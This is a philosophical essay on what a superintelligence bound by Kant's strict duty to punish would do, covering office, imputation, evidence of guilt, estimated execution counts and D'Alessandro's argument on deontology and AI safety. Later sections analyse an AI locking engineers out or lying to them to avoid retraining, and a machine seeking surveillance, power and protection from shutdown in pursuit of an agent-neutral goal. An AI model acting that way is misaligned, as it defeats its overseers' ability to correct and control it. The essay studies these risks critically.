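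A defective ruler still has a duty to improve. Kant says that whoever holds supreme power must change the way the state is governed, gradually and continually, until it works like a pure republic (6:340). His subjects may not force him to fulfil this or any other duty (6:319), and Kant says that reforms should come from the sovereign, not from a popular revolution. Subjects can still criticize the state, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant wanted a robust public sphere in which such criticism could prompt reform. Their representatives may also refuse some of the executive's demands (6:322).

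A human despot may ignore a duty that nobody can enforce, but a Kantian superintelligence does what it believes to be its duty whether or not anyone can force it to. Even if it had taken power in order to punish, it would have to give up lawmaking to the people's representatives and leave verdicts to juries, so other people would decide whom the state punishes and how severely. At most it could keep the executive office, and then it would have to carry out whatever penalties the representatives chose, even if they abolished the death penalty.

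Kant raises a similar concern about ruling and judging when he writes about land (6:324). A sovereign may not own private estates, because he might then get into disputes with other owners, and there would be no independent judge to settle them. A superintelligence that ruled a country and also owned its data centres would likewise be judge in its own case if it tried somebody for sabotaging one.

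The machine might try to exploit the word "gradually" to delay reform. Kant lets rulers postpone reforms until conditions are ripe (8:373). He also had some sympathy for Frederick the Great, an autocrat who called himself the first servant of the state. Capps and Rivers report that Kant wondered whether Frederick's relatively open autocracy might be a rational alternative to a republic. But he warned that autocracy is dangerous for a people because it easily becomes despotic (6:339). Frederick might have needed many years to train officials and prepare his subjects to govern themselves. A superintelligence could probably organise elections and juries much faster, so it would have less excuse for delay.

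The superintelligence could object that juries sometimes acquit murderers, and that it should keep giving the verdicts itself until people become better judges. This objection does not address Kant's argument for juries, which depends on who judges the defendant rather than how often they are right.

All this assumes that Kant's duty of obedience and his ideal of a republic are compatible. Capps and Rivers acknowledge that an absolute duty to obey the sovereign seems to contradict the categorical imperative. Jacobsen points out that Kant admitted working less thoroughly on some of the book's later sections, which deal with public right (6:209). Elsewhere, Kant limits obedience to whatever does not conflict with inner morality (6:371). An official could therefore refuse the machine's order to hang an innocent woman, but Kant would not let him overthrow the machine to save her.

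## Who counts as guilty, and how guilt could be known

Even a ruler who has the right to punish may punish only the guilty, and Kant thinks people can be guilty in ways that no court may act on. Someone can break a public law, do a moral wrong that no law forbids, or have a bad character and never do anything illegal. A superintelligence might learn far more about all three than a human court could. But Kant would let it punish only crimes, and no possible evidence could establish some of what it would need to know about the criminals.

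### Crimes, wrongs and bad character

Kant's treatment of lying shows how far he separates law from morality. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, he calls lying the greatest violation of a person's duty to himself as a moral being (6:429). Yet in the *Doctrine of Right*, he allows people to tell each other falsehoods, because the listeners are free not to believe them (6:238). A lie concerns the law only if it directly infringes someone's right, as when a man invents a contract to get hold of another person's property. No court may punish a husband for lying to his wife about where he spent the evening, though Kant severely condemns the lie.

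For Kant, some breaches of law don't belong in a criminal court (6:331). He would send a merchant who cheats a customer to a civil court, provided the customer could have detected the fraud. Theft and counterfeiting go to a criminal court because they endanger the whole commonwealth.

Courts have still less to do with bad character. A man may envy his friends, enjoy their misfortunes and feel no gratitude to anyone, and never break a law. Kant argues that other people can force me to do something that serves their ends, but cannot force me to adopt an end (6:381). A state that makes a miser pay for a hospital cannot make him care about the patients. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant warns that a legislator who used force to create a community with ethical aims would defeat those aims and make his political ones insecure (6:96).

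*Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?* argues that illegality still requires an ethical foundation, because if crimes were only acts that bring penalties, criminals would be merely imprudent. But it doesn't follow that immorality is enough to make an act illegal. A superintelligence could accept that citizens have a moral reason to obey the law without criminalizing every other moral failing.

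### Imputation and its degrees

Kant holds that anyone can impute a deed to someone, but only a judge or court can do so with legal consequences (6:227). A neighbour who watched a burglary through her window may be better placed than the judge to know who did it, but she can't convict anyone. The same is true of a superintelligence that has recorded every burglary in the city but holds no judicial office.

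A court also has to ask what the defendant knew. Kant calls an unintentional transgression a fault, and uses "crime" only for an intentional one that the person knows to be a transgression (6:224). A nurse who misreads a label and gives a patient a fatal dose has committed a fault, if she is answerable at all. If she read the label correctly and gave the dose anyway, she has committed a crime.

This distinction matters more when an enforcer is very good at tracing consequences. Kant holds that the bad results of a wrongful action can be imputed to the person who did it (6:228), and in a 1797 essay on lying he makes a liar answerable for results that nobody could foresee (8:427). Suppose a thief steals a car, and its owner takes a bus that crashes and kills him. A human court would rarely follow such a chain far. A superintelligence could follow thousands, and it might find many petty thieves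 answerable for a death. It still shouldn't execute them as murderers, because they intended only to steal, but Kant does not explain how much the deaths should add to their sentences.

Kant says that responsibility comes in degrees (6:228). A good deed has more merit if the person had to overcome greater natural obstacles, such as fear or strong desire, and a transgression is more culpable if those obstacles were small. Blame therefore depends partly on whether someone acted in agitation or with cool deliberation, so a man who plans a killing for a month is more to blame than one who kills in a rage.

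That agrees with what most courts do, but Joe Saunders, in *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility*, doubts that Kant is entitled to it. Kant holds that everything a person does is an event in nature determined by earlier events. The person can still be free because her reason, considered apart from the world we experience, is independent of those causes. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant discusses a man who tells a malicious lie. Kant says the man's upbringing and temperament explain the lie, but it is entirely his fault in the moment he tells it (A555/B583). Saunders imagines two people who each steal a chicken, one of them after somebody has drugged him. The drugged thief seems less responsible, but if a free choice is independent of everything in nature, it is unclear how a drug could make it less free.

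Claudia Blöser, in *Degrees of Responsibility in Kant’s Practical Philosophy* (2015), replies that Kant uses two notions of responsibility. A person either is accountable or is not, but can be more or less to blame for a particular action. A court could first ask whether the drugged man was accountable at all, and then how much to blame him. This seems sensible, but Saunders's difficulty remains, because the court still needs a reason to believe that the drug affected the man's free choice and not just his behaviour.

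### Acts that were legal at the time

*What Does Justice Look Like After the Singularity?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a superintelligence that uncovers old guilt with near-certainty. It suggests that the machine might not accept legality as a defence, and mentions slavery, which used to be legal, and factory farming, which still is. The post is speculative, and LessWrong marked it as not quite meeting its standard for new users, but it raises a fair question about what a Kantian enforcer would do with people who broke no law at the time.

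Kant's definitions count heavily against punishing people for what they did before it was illegal. Nobody can knowingly transgress a public law that does not yet exist. Kant replied to Beccaria that a criminal suffers punishment because he has willed a punishable action, but if the law was passed later, the action was not punishable when he willed it.

The slaveholder is a harder case, because Kant thinks there are natural laws, which reason can recognise as binding without any legislation (6:224). He also holds that everyone is born free, including the children of a man whom the state has enslaved for a crime (6:283). A planter who bought a child therefore violated her right, even if his country's laws allowed it, and he may well have known it. Since Kant says every violation of a right deserves punishment, the planter seems to deserve it too.

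But a court that punished the retired planter would have to enforce natural law directly, relying on the kind of private judgment that public laws are meant to replace. So a Kantian superintelligence should free the slaves and forbid slavery, but it apparently has to leave him unpunished. That is hard to accept when the wrong is grave and obvious, but Kant makes no exception for such wrongs.

The rule against retroactive punishment is easier to accept when the enforcer relies on a moral code that its subjects dispute. A machine might, for example, regard eating meat as a terrible crime. Kant condemns cruelty to animals, but he treats it as a violation of a duty to oneself (6:443), and nobody may enforce such duties. If the machine became a lawgiver and persuaded itself that a ban on meat was nevertheless compatible with right, it could apply the ban only to future conduct, so it could not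 arrest a man for having worked as a butcher in his youth.

### What complete evidence would settle

Kant writes in a note to the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the real morality of actions, even our own, is "completely unknown to us" (A551/B579). We can judge only people's empirical character, meaning the patterns in what they do and want. Nobody can discover how much of their conduct comes from free will and how much from nature, such as a fortunate temperament, so nobody can judge it with perfect justice. Kant later adds that people cannot be certain that their own intentions were pure in even a single action (6:392). Judging the heart would require a scrutiniser of hearts, a role he gives to God (6:439).

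A superintelligence could remove much ordinary ignorance. Suppose a rich man dies after drinking poisoned tea. The machine has a recording of his nephew making the tea, a record of the nephew buying the poison and messages in which the nephew discusses the dose. It also has a model that predicts the nephew's behaviour very accurately. It could establish that the nephew poisoned his uncle, knew what he was doing and intended his uncle to die.

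This would be enough to convict him. Frierson (2018) explains in *Another Look at Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* that people's motives, ends and even maxims are not directly relevant to whether their actions are rightful under Kant's theory of law. The prosecution has to prove that the nephew intended to kill, but not whether he did it for the inheritance or out of spite.

The machine could probably find that out too. If its model predicted that the nephew would have spared an uncle who had left everything to charity, greed would be the likely motive. It could make similar predictions about people who have done nothing wrong. Kant's *Groundwork* mentions a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business (4:397). Customers cannot easily tell him from a shopkeeper who is honest on principle, but the machine could predict what each would do if cheating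 were completely safe. It would then know their empirical characters better than the shopkeepers did.

But it still would not know how free they were. Kant says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:99) that if we had complete insight into a person's mind and circumstances, we could calculate his future conduct as reliably as an eclipse, and he would still be free. Saunders compares this to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that knows every force and position in the universe and can calculate the entire future. So the nephew cannot excuse himself by showing that the machine predicted the murder. The machine also cannot use its prediction to measure how free his choice was, because everything it observes is a natural event with natural causes. In a note to the *Doctrine of Virtue* (6:380), Kant says that we cannot explain why people follow their desires rather than the law, because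 an explanation would cite natural causes, and we would then no longer be thinking of the choice as free.

Saunders discusses Frierson's earlier suggestion that some observable facts, such as a properly functioning understanding, can serve as markers of responsibility. A superintelligence might check these markers more accurately than any psychiatrist. But Frierson concedes that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom, and he bases his choice of them on common-sense judgments about who is responsible. Saunders objects that Kant has to justify those very judgments. If Saunders is right, better brain scans would not help a machine justify them.

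Another proposal draws on Christine Korsgaard, who argues that we find our freedom when we deliberate. If I have to decide whether to spend the afternoon working, learning that you can predict my decision doesn't help, because I still have to make it. This is convincing about my own decision, but as Saunders points out, it gives an observer, such as a judge, no way to tell which other beings are free.

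Frierson thinks that Saunders expects too much of a philosophical theory, and that Kant had little interest in ranking other people's blame and worried more about people who excuse themselves. If I am about to steal a chicken and tell myself that I am not fully responsible because somebody drugged me, I am using a fact about my condition as permission to do wrong. On Frierson's account, courts need only ask which restrictions on conduct are necessary to secure everyone's freedom, so they can treat children and the mentally ill differently without first measuring how free they are.

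That would make things easier for a state that punishes to protect its citizens' freedom, but it would help a strict retributivist much less. If the state must punish the nephew because he deserves it, and what he deserves depends on whether he chose freely, then proving that he poisoned the tea doesn't prove that he deserves to die. Even a superintelligence that never convicted the wrong person might still have to assume, as human judges do, that the person it convicted had chosen freely.

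Kant would also object to some of the methods a superintelligence might use. He says that spying on other people's morals is offensive in itself, and that they may rightfully resist it because it violates the respect we owe them (6:466). On the same page he recommends drawing a veil of philanthropy over their faults. A machine that modelled every shopkeeper to find out who was honest at heart would be doing roughly what Kant condemns. He even objects to courts that force people to swear oaths, because this violates a freedom they must keep under any government (6:304). By the same reasoning, forcing people to let a machine read their thoughts is presumably worse.

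### Radical evil

In the *Religion*, Kant argues that all human beings, even the best, are evil by nature, so it might seem that an enforcer doesn't need to examine anyone's heart. Everyone cares about both morality and their own happiness. A good person pursues happiness only as far as morality allows, whereas an evil person obeys morality only when it doesn't require giving up too much happiness. Being evil in this sense doesn't mean loving evil for its own sake, and Kant doesn't blame it on our animal desires. He calls human evil "radical" because it corrupts this basic choice of priorities, from which a person's other maxims follow, and he holds each of us responsible for it.

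Frierson offers an explanation of how Kant can say this about everyone if people's motives are hidden. Most actions fit either order of priorities, since people often do good things for selfish reasons. But some actions, such as direct violations of other people's rights, could not come from a good maxim. Kant also denies that there is any middle ground between a good will and an evil one, so a single evil action reveals an evil will (6:20). He thinks human history supplies plenty of evidence (6:32–33).

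A deliberate robbery may show that the robber puts himself before morality, but someone can put himself before morality without robbing anyone. Kant distinguishes a person of good morals, whose conduct always complies with the law, from a morally good person, who complies because it is the law (6:30). The honest shopkeeper, who never cheats a customer, could still have an evil will in Kant's sense, and so be morally guilty without having committed a crime.

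Kant says that courts must not punish this general guilt (6:72). He thinks evil brings infinite guilt because it lies in a person's fundamental disposition and not just in particular acts, so everyone could expect infinite punishment. But he adds that a human court considers only the individual crime, not the disposition behind it. Benjamin Vilhauer accordingly distinguishes infinite retribution, which is due from the perspective of God and conscience, from equal retribution, which is due under public law.

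A machine that could predict behaviour might ignore this limit. Kant quotes a member of the English Parliament who said that every man has his price (6:38), and a superintelligence might be able to calculate it. It could find that one cashier would steal if she could take fifty pounds unnoticed, and that another would do so only for five million. Neither has stolen anything, and imputation requires a deed. A prediction about what someone would do in other circumstances is not one, even if it is certain to be correct. If the machine employed the first cashier, it could reasonably move her away from the till, but it could not justly imprison her.

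Frierson also points out that Kant leaves room for moral improvement. A person can undergo what Kant calls a revolution against her own evil, which appears as a long struggle to become better. She may be fundamentally good and still do some wrong. A court that treated radical evil as proof of everyone's guilt would ignore the difference between her and a person who has never tried to improve.

### An all-powerful judge

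Kant comes closest to describing an all-powerful punisher when he discusses God in the closing remark of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:488–491), which also contains his sayings about innocent blood and bloodguilt. He argues that we can understand what human beings owe one another, but not the moral relation between God and human beings.

Thomason explains that divine justice has a claim on us in the form of punitive justice. She quotes Kant's lectures, where he says it seems contrary to the order of things for punishment to depend on chance. But Kant calls the concept of such justice "transcendent", meaning that it goes beyond anything we could experience, and says it is quite empty for our practical reason. He also says that no particular being can be exercising this justice, which people may picture as a power above even Jupiter, because that being's judgments would then conflict with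 principles of right (6:489).

Kant then raises a problem about why God would have created the world. In the preface to the *Religion*, he says that morality leads people to the idea of a powerful moral lawgiver whose will contains the final end of creation. In the closing remark, he argues that we can think of this end only as coming from love, and so as human happiness. Justice limits how God may pursue it. But if the number of criminals kept growing and God punished every one strictly, punishment would seem to be the purpose of creation. Justice, which was supposed to limit God's purpose, would have replaced it, and by the principles of practical reason it would have been better not to create the world (6:490–491).

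Kant says that strict punishment by God seems to contradict the purpose of creation, and he takes this as further evidence that the subject is beyond us. He does not conclude that God must be lenient. In *Retributivism after Anselm*, Tuckness and Parrish claim that strict retributivism about human rather than divine punishment emerged no earlier than Kant. If they are right, it is striking that Kant found strict retribution easier to make sense of when human courts imposed it than when God did.

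A superintelligence would resemble the divine judge in a few respects: it might detect nearly every outward crime, it might be impossible to escape, and there might be no higher court to correct it. But it could not read hearts in Kant's sense, and it would have obligations. In the *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says there is no juridical relation between human beings and a being with only rights and no duties, because such a being, God, is not an object of possible experience. A superintelligence would be an object of experience, running on hardware in a particular place, and if it were Kantian it would have duties to the people it judged. It would also be a particular being, so if it tried to act as eternal justice, its judgments would conflict with principles of right for the reason Kant gives.

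The argument about creation applies less neatly to a ruler, which did not create its subjects. Kant also denies that the state exists to make them happy. A strict enforcer could therefore say that a state's whole purpose is to uphold right, so punishment has no other purpose to defeat. This is partly correct, but right itself exists to secure everyone's freedom under common laws, and a state could punish so many people that hardly anyone was left to enjoy that freedom. Kant recognises something like this danger when he lets the sovereign spare a large number of accomplices, though he allows this only because the state would otherwise dissolve.

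## What a superintelligence with a strict duty to punish would do

Taken together, Kant's claims about punishment suggest that a superintelligence that accepted them would kill a great many people. The argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. The superintelligence accepts Kant's moral principles and acts on them.
2. Those principles include a strict duty to punish the guilty.
3. The duty binds the superintelligence, and not only human officials.
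4. Many human beings are guilty of crimes, and some are guilty of murder.
5. A punishment must equal its crime, so murderers must die.
6. The superintelligence can find the guilty, and nobody can stop it from punishing them.
7. Therefore it will punish every criminal and kill every murderer.

The claims about the duty and the penalty come from Kant. The other claims are assumptions about the machine or about people. Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form.

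The argument's weakest premise is that the duty binds the machine. Kant ties the right to punish to a ruler's authority over subjects, so a superintelligence would acquire the duty only by holding an office, and Kant forbids seizing one. The duty is also slightly less strict than the argument claims, since Kant lets a sovereign reduce sentences that would destroy the state. The death penalty depends on the idea that a punishment must resemble its crime, which Kant applies very loosely to insults and theft. Many people are guilty of crimes, but Kant does not let courts punish selfishness or acts that were legal at the time. Also, no evidence could prove that a killer chose freely.

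The first premise protects people more than it seems to, because a machine that accepted everything in the *Doctrine of Right* would also accept published laws, juries and the ban on revolution. The most dangerous machine would be one that accepted only what the book says about punishment, without these limits.

These doubts are not very reassuring, because a machine would act on its reading of Kant even if that reading were wrong. But even a machine that believed all six premises might do very different things, depending on whether it thought the duty belonged to an office, concerned its own conduct or was agent-neutral.

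### Moral machines and safe machines

The closest published argument, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024), is about having children. The paper distinguishes AI that follows a plausible set of moral rules from AI that is safe, meaning it does not unduly harm or endanger humans. Deontology, a family of moral theories in which duties do not depend mainly on good consequences, looks like a promising source of rules for AI. It is popular, logicians have formalised parts of it, and it contains many prohibitions on harming people.

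D'Alessandro argues that an AI that followed deontological ethics could still be a disaster. Many deontologists think the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Having a child creates a person who will suffer as well as enjoy things. So unless the good in a typical life far outweighs the bad, having children seems to be wrong, and an AI that reached this conclusion might try to stop people from reproducing.

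D'Alessandro does not discuss punishment, so applying his argument to it is an inference. The inference is easy in one way, because a duty to punish requires a machine to harm people from the start, whereas the machine that opposes procreation needs several steps to get from a rule against harm to a plan that harms people. But his argument begins from principles that many deontologists hold, and few of them accept a strict duty to punish.

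One of D'Alessandro's observations applies to both cases. Most people who discovered that their moral theory permitted a catastrophe would take this as evidence against the theory, but he thinks we cannot rely on an AI to do the same. A human judge who had sent fifty people to the gallows in a week might begin to doubt retributivism, while a machine might carry on without questioning it.

### The official

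Suppose a country with a death penalty for murder puts a superintelligence in charge of its prisons. If the duty to punish comes with the post, the machine will execute the people the courts have condemned and leave everyone else alone. A murderer's remorse, his good behaviour and his children's letters will make no difference to it.

Human governments sometimes spare prisoners they have sentenced to death. Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026) records commutations or pardons in 24 countries in 2025, and Zimbabwe commuted all its death sentences. A Kantian superintelligence with this power would never use it for a murderer, because Kant rules out pardons for crimes between subjects. In Malaysia, 50 prisoners had exhausted their appeals by November 2025, but the government maintained a moratorium on executions. The superintelligence would end such a moratorium,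 at least for the murderers, unless the decision belonged to parliament, in which case it would have to wait.

An official who shows no mercy may still follow procedure strictly. In January 2025, Taiwan executed Huang Linkai, a man convicted of rape and two murders. According to Amnesty International, the authorities had not met two requirements the Constitutional Court had set for death penalty cases, and went ahead even though his lawyer had filed petitions that evening. A Kantian official would have had to delay the execution until the state met those requirements, even if the official was sure that Huang deserved to die.

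The superintelligence might also refuse to carry out some death sentences. Of the executions Amnesty International recorded in 2025, 46% were for drug offences. Hanging someone for carrying heroin goes beyond anything the ius talionis supports, so negative retributivism forbids it. If Kant's exemption for orders that conflict with inner morality covers excessive punishments as well as the punishment of innocent people, the machine could refuse to hang drug couriers. Singapore executed 17 people in 2025, 15 for drug offences and two for murder, and a strict Kantian machine might have executed only the two murderers.

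### Its own conduct

A machine that held no public office might still think it must never help a murderer escape punishment. If it worked as a legal assistant, it would refuse to draft a murderer's plea for clemency. If the police asked what it knew about a killing, it would tell them. But it would not hunt for killers, because it would not be responsible for other people's failures to punish them.

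A strict duty to punish seems fairly harmless until the machine considers its own future acts. D'Alessandro points out that philosophers often take such duties to cover an agent's later acts, and some think an agent should break a duty once now to avoid breaking it many times later. Suppose a machine that advises a parole board learns that its engineers will retrain it next month to recommend releasing a thousand murderers. It could lock the engineers out of their computers, which it would normally consider wrong, to prevent a thousand wrongs of its own.

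A machine could also try to avoid future wrongs without committing any in the process. It would then argue with the engineers but let them retrain it. Kant's reply to the medical college supports this restraint, since he refuses to let a court do an injustice for the sake of a greater good. D'Alessandro also asks whether the machine would regard its retrained successor as itself. If it didn't, it would have no more reason to interfere than a strict judge has to sabotage the appointment of a lenient one.

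He also mentions the danger that a machine might decide its engineers were making it a tool of injustice, and conclude that it may lie to them. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard reads Kant as allowing special principles for dealing with evil, so that a person may lie to a murderer who would otherwise make them a tool of his crime. But Korsgaard was thinking of people who plan to kill someone, and a Kantian would be very unlikely to put a parole board in the same category.

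### A goal of no unpunished crimes

An agent-neutral duty would be much more dangerous, because it would give the machine a goal about the state of the whole world. If the goal is fewer unpunished crimes, the machine has a reason to acquire anything that helps it catch and punish criminals.

A superintelligence with a strict duty to punish would want surveillance, because it could not otherwise catch a poisoner whom everyone believes to be innocent. It would want jurisdiction abroad, because murderers can flee and 113 countries had abolished the death penalty for all crimes by the end of 2025. By Kant's standard, murderers in those countries get less than they deserve. It would also want enough power to overrule lenient juries and to stop people from switching it off, since that would prevent it from punishing anyone.

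A strict duty to punish would give the machine no reason to prevent a murder that it was certain to punish. The surest way to avoid unpunished crimes is to have no people who could commit them, so sterilising humanity might serve the goal more efficiently than policing it. D'Alessandro raises the same possibility for a machine that considers procreation wrong. Other Kantian principles would forbid the plan, but a machine with only this goal would have no reason to reject it.

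Kant's text gives little support to an agent-neutral duty, but an official might still care about more than its own prisons. D'Alessandro cites the philosopher Richard Chappell's argument that someone who takes a moral rule seriously can hardly be indifferent to whether other people follow it. A machine with a duty of office might therefore prefer a world in which every state executed its murderers, and work towards that world as far as its other duties allowed.

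One obvious method would be to persuade governments to bring back the death penalty. In 2025, Chad and Peru set up commissions to study doing so. The president of Kyrgyzstan proposed it for crimes against women and children after someone abducted, raped and killed a 17-year-old girl, but the Constitutional Court blocked him in December. A machine that was better at arguing than any human lawyer could offer its help to all three governments without breaking a law. It would need to convince only a small group of leaders, rather than most people, as D'Alessandro says of his own case.

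### How many people would die

The number of executions would depend mostly on how many killers the machine could find. According to UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), intentional homicide claimed 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024. In a world of about eight billion people, that is roughly 410,000 victims. UNODC and UN Women's *Femicides in 2024* (2025) allows a rough check. It estimates that killers took the lives of 83,000 women and girls that year, and since about a fifth of all victims were female, the total should be around 415,000. For 2021, an exceptionally lethal year, UNODC's *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021* gave a figure of 458,000. (UNODC is the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime.)

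Courts convict far fewer killers than this. UNODC's *Criminal Justice System Response*, a chapter of its 2023 study of homicide, reports about four convictions for every ten victims in 82 countries, using data from 2021 or the latest available year. The figure was about eight in Europe, six in Asia and fewer than two in the Americas. If four in ten still holds worldwide, courts convict about 164,000 people a year.

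Amnesty International recorded 2,707 executions in 2025, the most since 1981, and believes China carried out thousands more. Of the recorded executions, 1,257 were for drug offences, so at most 1,450 were for murder.

| | Executions a year | Executions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in 2025, for all crimes | 2,707 | 7 |
| If states executed everyone now convicted of homicide | about 164,000 | about 450 |
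| If a machine found and executed every killer | about 410,000 | about 1,120 |

The middle estimate may be too high. UNODC had conviction data for only three African countries, while sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America together had almost two-thirds of the world's homicide victims in 2024. If courts throughout both regions convict as rarely as courts in the Americas do, the figure is closer to 140,000. Some countries' conviction figures also include attempted homicide.

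The estimate for full detection assumes one murderer per victim. A gang murder might lead to several executions, because Kant would also execute accomplices and anyone who ordered the killing, but a man who killed five people would be executed only once. UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026) also counts unlawful deaths where the killer intended only a serious injury, which Kant might not call murder. If a quarter of the deaths were like this, the total would fall to about 310,000. It would fall further because some killers are dead, insane or very young. The estimate also assumes that people would kill at the same rate if every killer were sure to be executed, which seems unlikely.

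The machine would execute far more people in its first year if it could solve old cases. At 400,000 killings a year, there were about eight million in the last twenty years. If each had a different killer and three-quarters of the killers are still alive, the machine would have six million people to execute at once.

Kant's exception for a large number of accomplices would not help them. Six million is fewer than one person in a thousand. Latin America and the Caribbean has the highest homicide rate of any region, but even there, twenty years of killings at the 2024 rate would make only about four people in a thousand guilty. States could lose that many subjects without dissolving, so the sovereign could not claim a case of necessity.

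### Handing over power with murderers in prison

Kant says the islanders must execute their last murderer before they dissolve their society. Suppose the world's governments agree to hand all their powers to a superintelligence on 1 January, and their prisons still hold thousands of murderers the day before. Kant's argument seems to apply here too if the handover would let the murderers escape punishment.

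When a government changes, its prisoners usually pass to the new one, and nobody thinks the outgoing ministers must execute everyone on death row before they leave office. If the superintelligence will rule by public laws and carry out existing sentences, the citizens can hand over power without leaving any murder unpunished. A short clause in the agreement would be enough to secure this, and a Kantian machine would honour it.

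But the governments might choose a machine they knew would open the prisons, or one that would control people without governing them. The citizens would then be in the islanders' position. They would know that the murderers were about to escape punishment and that they could still insist on punishing them. If Kant is right about the island, the citizens would share the bloodguilt unless they demanded the executions before midnight.

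This would be a large undertaking. At least 25,508 people were under sentence of death at the end of 2025, though many had not killed anyone. Kant would add the murderers imprisoned in countries without a death penalty, which would have to change their laws before they could lawfully execute them. About 3.6 million of the world's 11.6 million prisoners in 2024 had not yet received a sentence. Some are presumably murderers, but a court would have to convict them first. Governments that kept to the date would have to let some murderers go or kill people without a proper trial. Kant could not accept the second option, so he would probably tell them to postpone the handover, even though they might have to wait for years, unlike the islanders.

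In this case, citizens who took bloodguilt seriously would also have a reason to choose a harsh machine over a merciful one as their successor, because only the harsh one would execute their murderers. This seems a very bad reason, and people about to give up governing themselves for good would have more urgent concerns than whether their murderers are executed.

### Extinction, suffering and the innocent

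Fiction has come closer to this subject than academic work has. *Moral Reality Check (a short story)*, by the LessWrong user jessicata (2023), imagines a company where a researcher strengthens the concepts of reason and morality inside a language model. The system appeals to the categorical imperative and regards humans as defectors, who don't follow rules they could will for everyone. When another researcher asks whether this could lead to human extinction, the system replies that it raises the old question of when it is moral to kill an agent who acts immorally, and mentions the death penalty. It sees no need to kill people outright, since they might die out anyway once AIs had outcompeted them for jobs and bought up the land.

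This fictional machine aims to limit the influence of defectors, so it is not really a retributivist. It would presumably have no reason to punish them once they were powerless, whereas Kant's islanders execute a man they could safely leave behind. It also treats moral failings in general as grounds for restricting people, which Kant would not allow a court to do. A second system, trained by the researchers to criticise the first, replies that humans make their own laws and can change them, and that justice needs mercy. Kant would have had more sympathy with the point about laws than with the one about mercy.

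A story by jessicata describes how a machine with Kantian principles could cause human extinction even without a duty to punish, by competing fairly with people and declining to feed them. The story is not evidence of what real systems would do. Strict punishment is less likely to cause extinction. At 410,000 executions a year, the machine would need almost 20,000 years to kill as many people as are alive today, and people would keep having children. Negative retributivism also forbids it to kill everyone as a punishment, because most people have not committed murder and babies have not committed any crime.

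Some people who study AI risk worry more about futures with suffering on an enormous scale than about extinction. Much of that suffering might be a side effect, as the suffering of farm animals is a side effect of producing cheap meat. Punishment is different because the punisher intends the offender to suffer, or at least to bear a burden. A machine with a duty to punish would treat some suffering as required, so it could not avoid causing it by finding a painless way to do its job.

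Punishing murder would probably be a small part of the superintelligence's work. Suppose that one person in fifty has committed a theft that would earn Kant's penalty of forced labour. A machine that detected all of these thieves would have 160 million convicts to put to work, about fourteen times the world's present prison population. Their forced labour could cause more misery than the execution of murderers, and few of the convicts would have done anything their neighbours thought very wicked.

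The ius talionis makes Kant seem harsh, but it would also limit the damage. If nobody suffers more than he inflicted, the punishments for a year's crimes should do roughly as much harm in total as the crimes did. There are exceptions, such as executing five accomplices for one murder and, arguably, imposing years of forced labour for the theft of a coat. But the total harm could not grow without limit unless the machine punished people for the infinite guilt that Kant says everyone bears before God. Keeping prisoners alive for thousands of years to punish them would be worse than killing them, and perhaps worse than extinction. Kant's restriction of courts to particular crimes, with penalties equal to the crime, is therefore one of the most important parts of his theory for a designer to get right.

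Innocent people would still suffer. Negative retributivism forbids the machine to jail a murderer's sister because he has escaped, and the humanity formula forbids it to hold her hostage until he returns. But neither principle prevents the murderer's children from losing their father, and neither clearly protects their neighbours from constant observation. These burdens are not punishments, and any Kantian objection to them has to come from other rights.

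Mistaken convictions are a more direct violation. In June 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal of Oh Gyeong-mu, whom the state had executed for espionage in 1967 based on a confession that interrogators had obtained by torture. If 1% of the people courts now convict of homicide are innocent, executing everyone convicted would kill about 1,600 innocent people a year. A superintelligence should make far fewer mistakes, but it could not eliminate the risk.

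D'Alessandro discusses this difficulty for absolute prohibitions in general. An AI that refuses to take any action with even the slightest chance of causing serious harm can do almost nothing, but any higher level of acceptable risk is arbitrary. A machine that would never risk executing an innocent person could not execute anyone. One that required a 99.9% chance of guilt in each case, and estimated those chances accurately, could still kill about 400 innocent people a year.

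## Readings of Kant that weaken the duty

A superintelligence that hunted down every killer would be relying on a reading of Kant that many scholars now reject. They point out that he also treats punishment as a threat that deters people from wronging one another, and that he once imagined a state so well arranged that it would punish nobody. Some of them are trying to explain what Kant meant, while others keep his principles but reject some conclusions he drew from them. None of them is writing about machines, so the claims below about how a superintelligence would act extend their views.

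### Deterrence in the threat, desert in the execution

B. Sharon Byrd developed the most influential mixed theory in a 1989 article. She separates the threat of punishment from its execution. The state threatens punishment to deter crime, but when it carries out the threat, it must respect the criminal as an end. He must therefore be guilty and may not suffer more than he deserves. Thomas Hill defends a similar theory.

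Kant's lectures on ethics from the 1780s contain the clearest evidence for a deterrent purpose. According to a student's notes, Kant said governments punish to keep crimes from happening, not because one has happened (27:286). In the *Doctrine of Right*, he says the law has to work on people through their aversions (6:218–219), and he spares the shipwrecked man because no threat could have stopped him. Byrd also has a good answer to the charge that deterrence uses people. As Tunick reports it, the threat is addressed to everyone, and only someone thinking of breaking the law need feel restricted by it.

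But the lectures are more than a decade older than the *Doctrine of Right*, where Kant tells courts to establish that a man is punishable before they consider how punishing him might be useful. In *Against the Hybrid Interpretation of Kant's Theory of Punishment*, Pickering (2020) calls the textual evidence weak for the deterrent half of Byrd's reading and non-existent for its retributive half. According to Campbell, Pickering objects that Byrd turns Kant's claims about desert into claims about what deterrence means.

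In *Kant's Mature Theory of Punishment, and a First Critique Ideal Abolitionist Alternative*, Vilhauer argues that a duty to hinder wrongs does not imply a duty to punish them. He imagines "ticklebots" that always arrive in time to make a would-be criminal collapse in unbearable giggles. They would protect freedom without punishing anyone, so the need to protect freedom cannot by itself justify punishment. This difficulty matters more for a superintelligence, which might have many alternatives to threats, than for a king, who had few.

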